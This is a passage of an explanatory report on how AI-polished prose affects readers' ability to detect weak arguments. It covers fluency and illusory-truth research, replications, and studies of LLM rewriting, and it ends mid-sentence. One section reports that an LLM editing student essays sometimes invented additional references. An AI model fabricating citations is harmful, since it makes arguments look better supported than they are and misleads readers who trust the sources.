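# How fluent AI-assisted prose affects readers' ability to spot weak arguments

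## What does it mean for prose to be fluent and for an argument to be weak?

AI-assisted prose is text that a large language model (LLM) has corrected, rewritten or drafted for a human author. An LLM is an AI system that is trained on text and can write, rewrite and judge prose. It can turn rough notes into smooth, professional text in seconds and at almost no cost, even if the reasoning in them is poor. Readers who judge a case partly by how well its author writes may then find weak arguments more convincing than they should and miss mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

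Experiments are needed to find out whether fluent prose affects readers' ability to spot weak arguments. Those experiments depend on distinguishing between "clear", "well written" and "well argued", which people use almost interchangeably in ordinary speech.

### One argument in three wordings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives an argument three parts: premises, a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. Suppose a manager at a small firm that makes kitchen scales writes this:

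> we talked to three shops in poland and they all wants to order again so poland is our best market, we should put the money their

The core of it looks like this:

- Premise: Three Polish shops want to order again.
- Unstated premise: What three shops want shows how the whole Polish market will behave, and that it will beat the firm's other markets.
- Conclusion: Poland is the firm's best market.

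Philosophers call this standardising an argument. They discard repetition and digressions, turn rhetorical questions into plain claims and add whatever the author left unsaid. Here the unstated premise is the one that fails. Three shops are too few to represent a country, and the manager offers no figures for anywhere else. This is a hasty generalisation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes as overestimating the strength of an argument based on too small a sample for the confidence it implies.

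Correcting only the errors gives:

> We talked to three shops in Poland and they all want to order again, so Poland is our best market. We should put the money there.

A fuller polish gives:

> All three Polish retailers we consulted intend to reorder. Poland is therefore our strongest market, and we should concentrate our investment there.

All three versions have the same premises and conclusion, but the last sounds as if its writer has looked into the matter.

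### Quality, convincingness and fallacy

Argument quality is how well the premises are supported and how well they support the conclusion. Many textbooks test it by asking whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) describes such premises as reasons that could be true, that tell why one could accept the conclusion, and that need no other reason to support it. The premises of the scales argument are acceptable and relevant but not sufficient.

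Researchers who train computers to grade arguments distinguish an argument's strength from its convincingness, which is how strong it seems to readers. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), which presents a collection of 5,285 graded arguments, separates "cogency", meaning that the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, from "effectiveness", meaning how persuasively the author states the case. Effectiveness covers arrangement, clarity, fitting style, emotional appeal and the author's apparent credibility. An LLM can improve nearly all of these without changing the premises.

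Clearer wording might expose an argument's flaws as well as hide them, because a reader has to understand the premise to notice that it covers only three shops. The definitions don't determine which effect is larger.

From here on, "fallacy" means a recognised pattern of reasoning in which the premises do not support the conclusion as claimed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts from a different working definition, an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". That captures why fallacies matter, but if every fallacy seems good by definition, nobody can ask whether polished prose makes fallacies seem better. Specialists have not agreed on a definition, and some want to drop persuasiveness from it.

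A hasty generalisation has the same flaw however it is worded, but some other fallacies depend on their wording. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century logician, gave the example of someone who argues that unbounded freedom of speech must be good for the state, because it serves the community's interest that each individual should enjoy perfectly unlimited liberty of expressing his sentiments. The premise restates the conclusion in grander words. Editing both halves into the same plain vocabulary would expose the circularity, while varying the vocabulary for elegance would hide it better. Equivocation, in which a term changes meaning partway through an argument, is just as sensitive to editing. Improving the prose without changing the flaw is therefore easy for some fallacies and hard for others, and results from one kind need not hold for the rest.

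### Fluency and polish

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to take in. It depends on the reader as well as the text, so a specialist may read quickly through a paragraph that a newcomer finds difficult. Polish is a property of the text alone, and means that the wording is correct, well organised and professional-sounding. A polished text may still be hard to read.

LLMs tend to write polished prose by default. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, describe the familiar AI style as polished phrasing, hedging, affirming phrases and highly regular structure. They link it to post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They had raw and post-trained versions of the same models continue the same human-written openings. Pangram, a program that detects AI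 text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the raw models'. A detector responds to recognisable style rather than to polish itself, but the gap shows that the style comes largely from post-training.

It is tempting to assume that such text is also easier to read. Standard readability formulas suggest the opposite. The best known, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only sentence length and word length:

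Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. The Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level combines the same two measures but expresses the result as a US school grade, so a higher number means harder text. The corrected version of the scales argument has 26 words, 32 syllables and two sentences, and scores about 90 on Reading Ease. The polished version has 24 words, 40 syllables and two sentences, and scores about 54. Its sentences are slightly shorter, but it scores lower because of long words like "retailers", "consulted" and "investment".

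Two short sentences are weak evidence, but larger samples show the same tendency. In *Not too long do read* (2025), LLM summaries of scientific papers scored as harder to read than summaries by human researchers on all seven formulas tried, and harder than the papers' own abstracts. Newer models do not seem to have fixed this. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) found that texts by students of English as a foreign language scored as more complex when written with more advanced LLMs than with earlier ones. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) links heavier LLM involvement to more complex abstracts in US grant applications.

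Readability formulas are crude because they don't measure whether the main point comes first or whether one sentence leads to the next. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) used a measure closer to the act of reading. They trained a model on eye-tracking records to predict how long people look at each word, then applied it to 496 news articles and to rewrites of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, which slow readers down, but placed them where context made them more predictable, which speeds readers up. Predicted time per word rose by 1.57%, but the rewrites were slightly shorter, so predicted time for the whole article fell by 1.19%. These are averages of predictions, and the model's typical error for a single text was about 8% of reading time, so the safest conclusion is that rewriting made little difference to reading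 effort.

Readers' judgments of clarity can differ from readability scores. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) showed 99 people pairs of fact-checking articles, one written by a human and one by an older LLM such as GPT-4, without mentioning AI. In the larger collection from which the pairs came, the LLM articles scored as harder to read on two readability formulas. Yet in 62% of the 495 responses, readers preferred the LLM article for clear and understandable language, and in almost as many they found it more persuasive. They praised its focus, organisation, and calm, professional tone. They were still more likely to prefer an LLM article for clarity when its Flesch–Kincaid grade was lower, which indicates easier text. The LLMs also chose the content of their articles, so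 the preference cannot be attributed to wording alone.

The same text can therefore be polished, score as difficult on a readability formula, take an average amount of time to read and seem clear to the reader. Psychologists have mostly studied fluency by changing features such as the typeface or the familiarity of a statement. Their results apply to AI-assisted prose only to the extent that polish produces the same feeling of ease, and researchers need to show that it does in each case.

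### Three degrees of AI help

"Written with AI" covers jobs that do very different things to an argument.

Correcting means fixing spelling, grammar and punctuation. It leaves the argument almost unchanged, though a comma can change what a sentence claims. "The Polish shops which ordered early want more stock" is about some of the shops. With commas around "which ordered early", it is about all of them.

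Rewriting changes the wording, the sentences and often the order, but is supposed to keep the content. Cekini and colleagues gave their LLM typical instructions. It was to cover the same facts and attributed statements, without adding anything or omitting anything of substance, in its own wording, sentence structure and paragraphing. But small choices of wording carry evidence. A rewrite of the scales memo might read "Retailers in Poland report strong repeat demand, making it our most promising market." This leaves out that there were only three retailers, the detail that gave readers their best chance of noticing the flaw. Another rewrite might read "Early signs from three Polish retailers suggest that Poland could become a strong market." This argument is better than the original because it claims less, so a reader would be right to rate it higher.

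Drafting means that the LLM composes the text from a topic, a position or a few notes, as with the articles in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. An LLM asked to make the case for Poland may add claims about shipping costs, household incomes and a rival's withdrawal, some of them true. The human and LLM texts then contain different arguments for the same conclusion, so comparing them tests the effects of the prose and the argument together.

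Only studies of correction come close to testing prose by itself, though studies of rewriting can also do so if someone checks that the premises and the strength of the conclusion haven't changed.

### Accepting more, or telling apart less

Suppose polished prose does lead readers to accept more weak arguments. They might have become readier to accept arguments in general, sound ones included. That is a change in response bias. Or they might have become worse at telling sound arguments from weak ones, which is a loss of sensitivity. ("Sound" here just means that the premises are acceptable and give enough support.)

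Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure readers' ability to tell sound arguments from weak ones separately from their overall willingness to accept arguments. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes how the theory applies to reasoning. Each argument gives a reader some impression of its strength, and the reader accepts the argument if that impression passes a personal threshold. Impressions vary, so sound arguments form one bell curve along the scale of strength and weak arguments form another, lower down and overlapping the first. Response bias is the position of the threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d-prime").

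Two percentages are enough to estimate it. Let H be the share of sound arguments that readers accept and F the share of weak ones that they accept. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A reader who accepts sound and weak arguments equally often has a d′ of zero. A companion measure, c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2, locates the threshold, and lower values mean a more lenient reader.

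Here are some invented results for one set of arguments in rough and in polished wording:

| Condition | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough wording | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Polished wording, outcome A | 90% | 46% | 44 points | 1.38 | −0.59 |
| Polished wording, outcome B | 80% | 45% | 35 points | 0.97 | −0.36 |

In outcome A, readers accept far more weak arguments than they did with rough wording, and more sound ones too. Their d′, which measures how well they tell sound arguments from weak ones, hardly changes, so only their threshold for accepting an argument has shifted. In outcome B, they accept 50% more weak arguments than they did with rough wording, but no more sound ones. Their d′ falls by 0.4, so they have become worse at telling the two apart, and they are also somewhat more lenient.

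In outcome A, subtracting F from H would have been misleading, because the gap shrinks from 50 points to 44 even though readers discriminate as well as before. Research on belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion, had this problem. For decades, most psychologists in the field compared raw acceptance rates and concluded that believable conclusions made people reason less well. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability mostly made people more willing to accept arguments. It did not generally change how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones, though it did seem to for some, depending on their reasoning ability. Polished prose could plausibly work in the same way. But presentation can also affect sensitivity. In *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, Trippas,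 Handley and Verde (2014) printed logic problems in a hard-to-read font, and students' scores on a measure closely related to d′ dropped from 0.92 to 0.51.

Readers in outcome A can regain their earlier accuracy by being stricter. If they raise their threshold until they accept only 30% of weak arguments, they will still accept about 80% of sound ones, as they did with the rough text. Readers in outcome B who do the same will accept only about 67% of sound ones, so they need some other help in seeing the flaw.

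Experimenters who show readers only weak arguments cannot tell these outcomes apart, because they would record a rise from 30% to 46% in one case and from 30% to 45% in the other. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* makes the same point about false news, which people may believe either because they cannot tell true from false or because they accept too readily whatever they read. Experimenters therefore need to include sound arguments as well, in both wordings.

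Researchers also need to know which arguments are weak. Formal rules settle this for the logic puzzles in belief-bias research, but somebody has to judge a memo about kitchen scales, and a judge who reads the polished version may be swayed by it too. It is safer to introduce the flaw before anyone works on the prose, for instance by cutting a survey from three hundred shops to three.

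## Does text that is easy to read seem truer, and does it hide errors?

Psychologists were studying the effects of easy reading long before LLMs could write. Many of them think that when a statement is easy to read, people take that as a sign that it is true. Some think people also check easy text less carefully. Readers who believe easy text too readily can compensate by being stricter about what they accept, but being stricter won't help them spot a weak argument if they don't check it. The evidence that ease affects belief is much stronger than the evidence that it affects checking.

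### How ease could turn into belief

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, explains the effect on belief as a mistake about where a feeling comes from. With the effect on checking added, the theory has four steps:

1. Something makes a text easy to process. It may be a clear typeface, familiar content or a coherent line of thought.
2. The reader feels the ease.
3. The reader takes the feeling as an answer to whatever question is at hand. Someone wondering whether a claim is true takes ease as a sign of truth, and someone wondering whether they have met it before takes it as a sign of familiarity.
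4. Because the text now seems familiar and true, the reader sees less need to examine it.

Readers can make this mistake because ease feels much the same whatever causes it. A text can be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the light is poor or the arguments are incoherent, and the reader often can't tell which. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, people who read exercise instructions in a difficult typeface expected the exercise to be more demanding. A director who reads the polished memo about Polish retailers might make the same mistake in reverse, and expect the plan to go smoothly because the memo is easy to read.

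Schwarz says people judge a claim by whether it fits what they already know, is coherent, is supported by evidence, is believed by others and comes from a credible source. They can look for facts on each point or go by how the claim feels, and a feeling of ease favours acceptance on all five. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues tested the point about other people's beliefs. They played recordings of a group discussion and asked listeners how widely people shared an opinion voiced in it. Listeners who heard the opinion once estimated 57% on average. Those who heard it from three different speakers reasonably gave a higher estimate, 72%. But those who heard one speaker give it three times estimated 67%, although the repetitions added no information about what anyone else thought.

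The third step fails when readers notice that the ease or difficulty has an irrelevant cause. Schwarz reports that if readers realise a text is hard to read because of its typeface, the difficulty no longer affects their judgment of what the text describes. Conversely, people who find something easy despite something they believe is distracting, such as music, give the feeling of ease more weight. So a director who knows that software smooths every memo in the firm has reason to discount the smoothness, but she has to remember this while she is reading.

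Relying on ease can be reasonable. Readers stumble over contradictions and over claims that clash with what they know, so a text that reads easily has passed a rough test of consistency. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argues that people learn from experience that ease and truth tend to go together. When he paired ease with falsehood in a training phase, people afterwards judged easier statements less true. Those who had learned this pairing from colour contrast also applied it to statements that were easy because they had seen them before. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* makes a similar case with a formal model, in which believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate overall, provided that the source usually tells the truth. On either account, ease is a useful guide only where it tends to accompany truth, and it will mislead readers when smooth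 text becomes as easy to produce for bad reasoning as for good.

### Do easy statements seem truer?

In the classic study *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied how easy statements were to read without changing their content. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones, and some were false. Some statements appeared in strong blue or red on a white screen, others in paler colours such as yellow or light blue. Students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to see.

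The effect was small, with a d of about 0.13. This d (not the d′ that measures sensitivity) is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The effect may also be unreliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies with high- and low-contrast statements. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they judged them no truer. Sudden switches from hard to easy text, which earlier work had suggested would strengthen the effect, made no difference either. Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

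A picture can also make a claim easier to process. Newman and colleagues asked some people whether the singer Nick Cave was alive and others whether he was dead. Adding a photograph of him made people in both groups more likely to say yes, though it could not have been evidence for both claims. Schwarz attributes this to the photograph making either claim easier to imagine.

Repetition is the best-documented source of ease. In the original experiment, Hasher and colleagues (1977) had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated each time and others were new. Average ratings for the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

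*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled the studies available up to 2006 on whether repeated statements seem truer. The effect was d = 0.39 when researchers compared ratings of the same statements at first and second sight, and 0.53 when they compared repeated statements with new ones in the same session. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this gave an effect of 0.37, on a measure nearly identical to d. If ratings of repeated and new statements form bell curves of equal width, an effect of that size means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time,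 instead of the 50% expected if repetition had no effect.

The effect depended heavily on what people did when they first saw a statement. It was 0.47 in experiments where they simply read the statement and 0.42 where they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was. Where they had to judge its truth immediately, the effect was 0.10, which is hard to distinguish from zero. General warnings that some statements might be false had no detectable effect. But when people were told that particular statements were false or came from an unreliable source, repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. Most of these comparisons are between separate experiments, which may differ in other ways, but they suggest that readers gain more from checking each claim as they read it than from resolving to be careful in general.

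Repetition seems to change readers' willingness to accept statements more than their ability to tell true ones from false ones. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In signal detection theory, that looks like a more lenient threshold for accepting a statement. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) applies a diffusion model to response times, treating a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence towards "true" or "false". Repetition gave "true" a head start, which is a response bias, but on one way of timing the decision it also made evidence for "true" build up faster. Experiments on trivia can't show much about whether repetition makes readers worse at telling true from false, because researchers deliberately choose statements whose truth most people don't know,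 which leaves readers little ability to lose.

Rhyme is closer to a choice that a writer makes. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) changed a word in little-known rhyming sayings to remove the rhyme, so that "woes unite foes" became "woes unite enemies". People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate. The advantage largely disappeared when the experimenters told participants to separate what a saying claimed from how poetic it was, as Schwarz's theory would predict. But rhymes are also pleasant to read, and the experiment could not separate the effect of pleasure from the effect of ease.

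Long words can lower readers' opinion of a writer. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, took essays from applicants to graduate school and replaced many of the words with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The more words he replaced, the less willing readers were to admit the applicant. A thesaurus often supplies the wrong word, so readers may have been marking down bad English. But when Oppenheimer shortened the words in a dense dissertation abstract, readers thought its author more intelligent. When he printed a text with too little toner, so that the cause of the difficulty was obvious, readers overcorrected and judged the author more favourably than they did with normal print.

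Oppenheimer's readers judged authors, not whether claims were true, but his results still make it harder to explain the appeal of AI prose by ease of reading alone. LLMs tend to use longer and rarer words than people do, yet readers in Zhou and colleagues' comparison tended to find the LLM articles clearer. One possible reason is that LLMs put long words where readers expect them, as Cekini and colleagues' reading-time estimates suggest, whereas swapping in words from a thesaurus ignores what readers expect. Readers may also like polish for reasons that have little to do with ease.

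### Do readers catch more errors when the print is hard to read?

Believing an easy-to-read claim is less of a problem if the reader still notices when something is wrong with it. To test whether easy reading makes errors harder to notice, psychologists have mostly made text harder to read and checked whether readers noticed more errors.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, used an old trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark. The usual answer is "two", even from people who know that the Ark was Noah's. Song and Schwarz warned 32 students that some questions might have no correct answer, and told them to write "can't say" for those. They printed the questions in either black Arial or a grey script typeface. In Arial, 88% of the students answered "two", compared with 53% in the script.

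They also asked a sound question, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The share who correctly answered "Switzerland" also fell by exactly the same amount, from 88% to 53%. Judged only by how often students gave the obvious answer, the difficult print made them warier of both questions but no better at telling the good one from the bad one. But "can't say" answers to the Moses question rose from 6% to 40%, and nobody gave that answer to the Swiss one, so some of the extra wariness was directed at the flawed question. A second experiment, with 60 students and a question about Joshua being swallowed by a whale (it was Jonah), found a similar but weaker pattern. Wrong answers fell from 47% to 23%, and the drop in correct answers about Switzerland was small enough to be due to chance.

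Experiments this small need repeating, and the repeats have given different results. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which Meyer and Frederick put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston. The wrong answer, "two", came from 69% of those who read it in normal print and 66% of those who read it in difficult print, a gap that could easily be chance. Unlike Song and Schwarz, Meyer and Frederick did not warn people about faulty questions. *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)* (Kwon, 2024) kept the warning and got a result closer to the original, with 92% answering "two" in Arial and 69% in the script. This time, the difficult print did not worsen answers about Switzerland. Perhaps difficult print helps only people who already know to look for mistakes. But Kwon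 analysed just 51 people, and the result was only narrowly statistically significant.

Reasoning problems are a closer match for weak arguments, because in both the reader has to reject a conclusion that looks right. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The best known asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Forty Princeton students took the test, half of them in small, hard-to-read type. That half got 2.45 puzzles right on average, against 1.90 for those who had normal print. The researchers thought that students given the harder type had mistaken the difficulty of reading for the difficulty of the puzzles, and so had thought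 harder. The finding appeared in several bestselling books.

Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 participants. The average score was 1.43 in normal print and 1.42 in difficult print. Within the margin of error, difficult print could have raised or lowered scores by at most 0.06 of a puzzle. Of the 17 experiments, only the original found significantly higher scores with difficult print.

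They also found that the original result depended entirely on one puzzle, about machines making widgets. Of the 20 students who read it in difficult print, 16 solved it, compared with 4 of the 20 who read it in normal print. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the normal-print group had apparently done unusually badly by chance. If that group had done as well as the other Princeton students, the original result would not have been statistically significant.

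Alter and his co-authors replied that the effect might exist only in able people, since extra thought doesn't help someone who cannot solve the puzzle. Meyer and colleagues tested this and found no benefit from difficult print at Yale or among people who scored well on a test of general intelligence. They also told some participants which tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. The 2,145 who could then solve all three puzzles had averaged 2.46 correct answers at the first attempt in normal print and 2.45 in difficult print. People took about 53 seconds with the difficult print and 50 with the normal print, but they may have spent the extra time reading. In one experiment, participants' pupils, which widen during mental effort, were no wider with the difficult print.

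Results with syllogisms, short logical arguments with two premises and a conclusion, are no better. Alter and colleagues had reported that difficult print helped people reject invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. Meyer and colleagues list one later experiment that found an effect of type on syllogisms and four that did not. In one of those four, by Trippas, Handley and Verde, students became worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in Many Labs 2 (2018), a project that replicated well-known experiments at many sites. *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, reports their result as d = −0.03, compared with 0.64 in the original.

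A few small effects of difficult print may be real. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, studied people's tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. Hard-to-read type had no reliable effect on this tendency among 158 people in the laboratory but reduced it in a larger group. In more than 12,000 bets on American football, Meyer and Frederick found that difficult type reduced betting on the favourite from 61.5% to 60.0%. Effects this small, which appear or disappear depending on how the question is worded, are poor evidence that difficulty makes people think carefully.

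These failures weaken the case for the fourth step of the theory, in which ease lowers scrutiny, but they don't refute it. Nearly all the experiments compare ordinary print with print that is harder to read. Ordinary print may already be so easy to read that making it harder only wastes effort, but turning a clumsy paragraph into a graceful one could still make readers less critical. Research on typefaces provides little direct evidence for or against this, because changing the typeface affects how easily readers can see the words but doesn't change the sentences.

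### Can impressive wording hide a poor explanation?

Some wording seems to sway readers even though it isn't easy to read. Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people descriptions of real psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble switching their point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which merely restates the finding. Some of the explanations also included a remark that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobes, which was irrelevant to whether the explanation worked.

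Every group rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. But ordinary adults and students taking a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying when irrelevant neuroscience was added, especially when the explanations were bad. Neuroscience experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when the irrelevant neuroscience was included.

This design is much closer to a test of weak arguments than trivia is. The bad explanations were circular, like Whately's argument for free speech, and including good ones shows whether readers could still tell the two apart. Non-experts in the original study seemed to lose some of that ability, because irrelevant neuroscience raised their ratings of bad explanations more than good ones. Later work has confirmed that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more appealing, but not that it narrows the gap between good and bad ones.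 Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students and found that it raised ratings of good and circular explanations alike, which looks more like a general rise in approval than a loss of the ability to tell them apart. Brain images added nothing to the effect of the text. Jargon from social science, and even from sciences such as physics, had less appeal than neuroscience, so technical language in general may have a weaker effect than the original study suggests.

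In 2024 Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments on adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations. The additions raised people's ratings modestly overall, though the effect varied a great deal between studies. It was larger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was, or how well they thought they understood it, than when they rated how convincing it was. This is somewhat reassuring, because a reader can find a polished memo clear or satisfying without accepting its recommendation. It is also a reason to check what experimenters asked people to rate.

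Adding neuroscience to an explanation makes it longer and usually harder to read, so ease of processing probably doesn't explain the effect. People may take the neuroscience as a sign that the writer knows the subject, or they may believe that a proper explanation of behaviour has to mention the brain. In both cases, readers infer something about the content from its wording, and in that respect the effect is closer to that of polish than of fluency.

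In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, Pennycook and colleagues (2015) asked students to rate how profound they found sentences that were grammatical but meant nothing in particular. Computer programs had assembled the sentences at random from fashionable spiritual vocabulary. One example was "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 stood for "somewhat profound" and 3 for "fairly profound", the average rating was 2.6. About a quarter of the students gave average ratings of 3 or more.

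High ratings might only mean that some people call everything profound, so Pennycook and colleagues added well-known inspirational quotations in later studies to measure how well each person separated meaningful sentences from meaningless ones. People who did better on tests of reflective thinking tended to separate them better, which suggests that spotting empty sentences takes more than a tendency to give low ratings. The experiments didn't compare the nonsense with plainly worded versions, which could hardly exist, so they show more about who is misled by impressive wording than about how much the wording raises ratings. Few business memos are this empty, and an LLM that rewrites a weak argument normally leaves some claim in it for the reader to test.

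### When do surface features matter most?

In Weisberg and colleagues' study, experts could see that the brain science was irrelevant, but ordinary readers could not. The elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo developed in the 1980s to explain persuasion, centers on this kind of difference. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are willing and able to do this are persuaded by strong arguments and put off by weak ones. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion. People who lack the motivation or ability rely more on peripheral cues, such as the speaker's reputation or the number of arguments. In the model, these are the ends of a scale, and most reading falls in between.

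In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had students listen to a proposal that all final-year students should have to pass an extra exam before graduating. The students heard either strong or weak arguments, and learned that the proposal came from either an expert commission or a class at a local high school. The experimenters told half of them that the exam might start the next year, and the other half that it would not start for ten years, after they had left. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source.

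If polish works as a peripheral cue, it should help weak arguments most with readers who are hurried, uninterested or new to the subject. A director with forty memos to read would be more at risk than one whose job depends on the outcome. Song and Schwarz suggest that people may also read fluent text less carefully because it feels familiar. They cite two studies in which people processed persuasive messages less carefully when the messages were familiar.

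But the same model gives a reason to expect the opposite. Readers need ability as well as motivation to judge an argument, and confusing prose reduces their ability. In 1976, Petty, Wells and Brock distracted students who were listening to an argument, and found that the distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. A page full of errors and tangled sentences might distract readers in much the same way. If it does, cleaning up the prose would help them notice that three shops are too few to represent a market, and the weak argument would become less persuasive. The elaboration likelihood model therefore doesn't predict a single effect of good writing. The effect depends largely on whether the rough version was so bad that readers struggled to follow it, and on whether they cared enough to put the effort they saved into judging the argument.

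The evidence on repetition only partly fits the model. The effect nearly vanishes when people judge a statement's truth at first reading, which is consistent with the model. The model fits less well with Ye and colleagues' observation that the effect has persisted in experiments that paid people for accuracy, and in others where people had relevant knowledge. Differences in cognitive ability also hardly seem to matter. Motivation and ability may protect readers only when something prompts them to apply both to the claim they are reading.

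### From single statements to arguments

The effect of repetition, which makes claims seem somewhat truer, has the strongest support and survived a large meta-analysis that corrected for missing results. The finding that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more appealing has also held up, though the effect varies in size and does less to make explanations convincing than to make them satisfying. The findings on rhyme and needlessly long words are plausible but rest on much less evidence. Colour contrast has a small effect at best. The claim that hard-to-read print makes people reason better has failed in tests on thousands of participants, and the effect of such print on answers to trick questions remains unsettled.

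Most of this research used single statements rather than arguments. Nothing in the sentence "Osorno is in Chile" helps a reader work out whether it is true, so someone who doesn't know the answer has little to go on except a feeling. An argument may include details that reveal its flaws. The scales memo mentions that the firm consulted three retailers, and a reader who stops at that number can find the flaw without knowing anything about Poland. This protects readers of arguments in a way that people rating trivia are not protected, but only if they stop at the number and the rewrite has kept it.

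## What does AI editing change in an argument besides its wording?

An LLM editing a text sometimes leaves the argument as it was and sometimes repairs it or replaces it with a different one, depending partly on what the author asks for. Researchers can find out what a rewrite has kept by comparing the text before and after.

### Smoother text with the same flaws

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) prompted six language models to improve student essays and some very short arguments in English and German. They compared each original with its rewrite on 57 measures, from word length to how sentences relate to each other. Two models produced barely legible text, so the results come from the other four, all older open models.

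On average, the essays became 5% to 37% shorter, while the very short arguments grew by about 40%, apparently because the models added detail. The rewrites used longer words, and those by the larger models scored as harder to read. Llama 3.1, the largest model, mostly merged or reworded existing sentences and seldom added or deleted whole ones. It also tended to make the tone more neutral.

Scores for coherence and persuasiveness rose in nearly every comparison, but they came from LLMs that Huber and Niklaus had prompted to rate the texts, so they are weak evidence about human readers. Two reviewers with a background in computer science also compared originals with rewrites, without knowing which was which, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. They agreed on about 66% of the texts, which is about how often two people would agree if each picked the rewrite 79% of the time at random.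 The reviewers therefore seem to have shared a general preference for the rewrites, but no view about which ones were better.

None of these measures tests whether the premises support the conclusion. When Huber and Niklaus read a sample of the rewrites closely, they found no sign that Llama 3.1 checked the logic. One student claimed that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars and make them drive down stairs. The rewrite neither explained nor removed this doubtful claim. When an author had cited references, the model sometimes invented more. This is worse than leaving a flaw alone because it makes the argument look better supported than it is.

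A classifier also labelled fewer sentences as premises in the rewritten essays, with between five and nine fewer per essay in one collection. Huber and Niklaus think this is because the model merged premises with claims. Merging can easily lose a detail, such as the number of shops in the scales memo, though it doesn't have to.

### Firmer claims and softer ones

An argument can get better or worse without any change to its premises if its conclusion claims less or more. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether rewriting preserves how certain a text sounds. They had five LLMs paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrite them for newspaper readers and patients. Another LLM then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. People often disagree about this, but the LLM's judgments were closer to the average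 human judgment than a typical individual's were.

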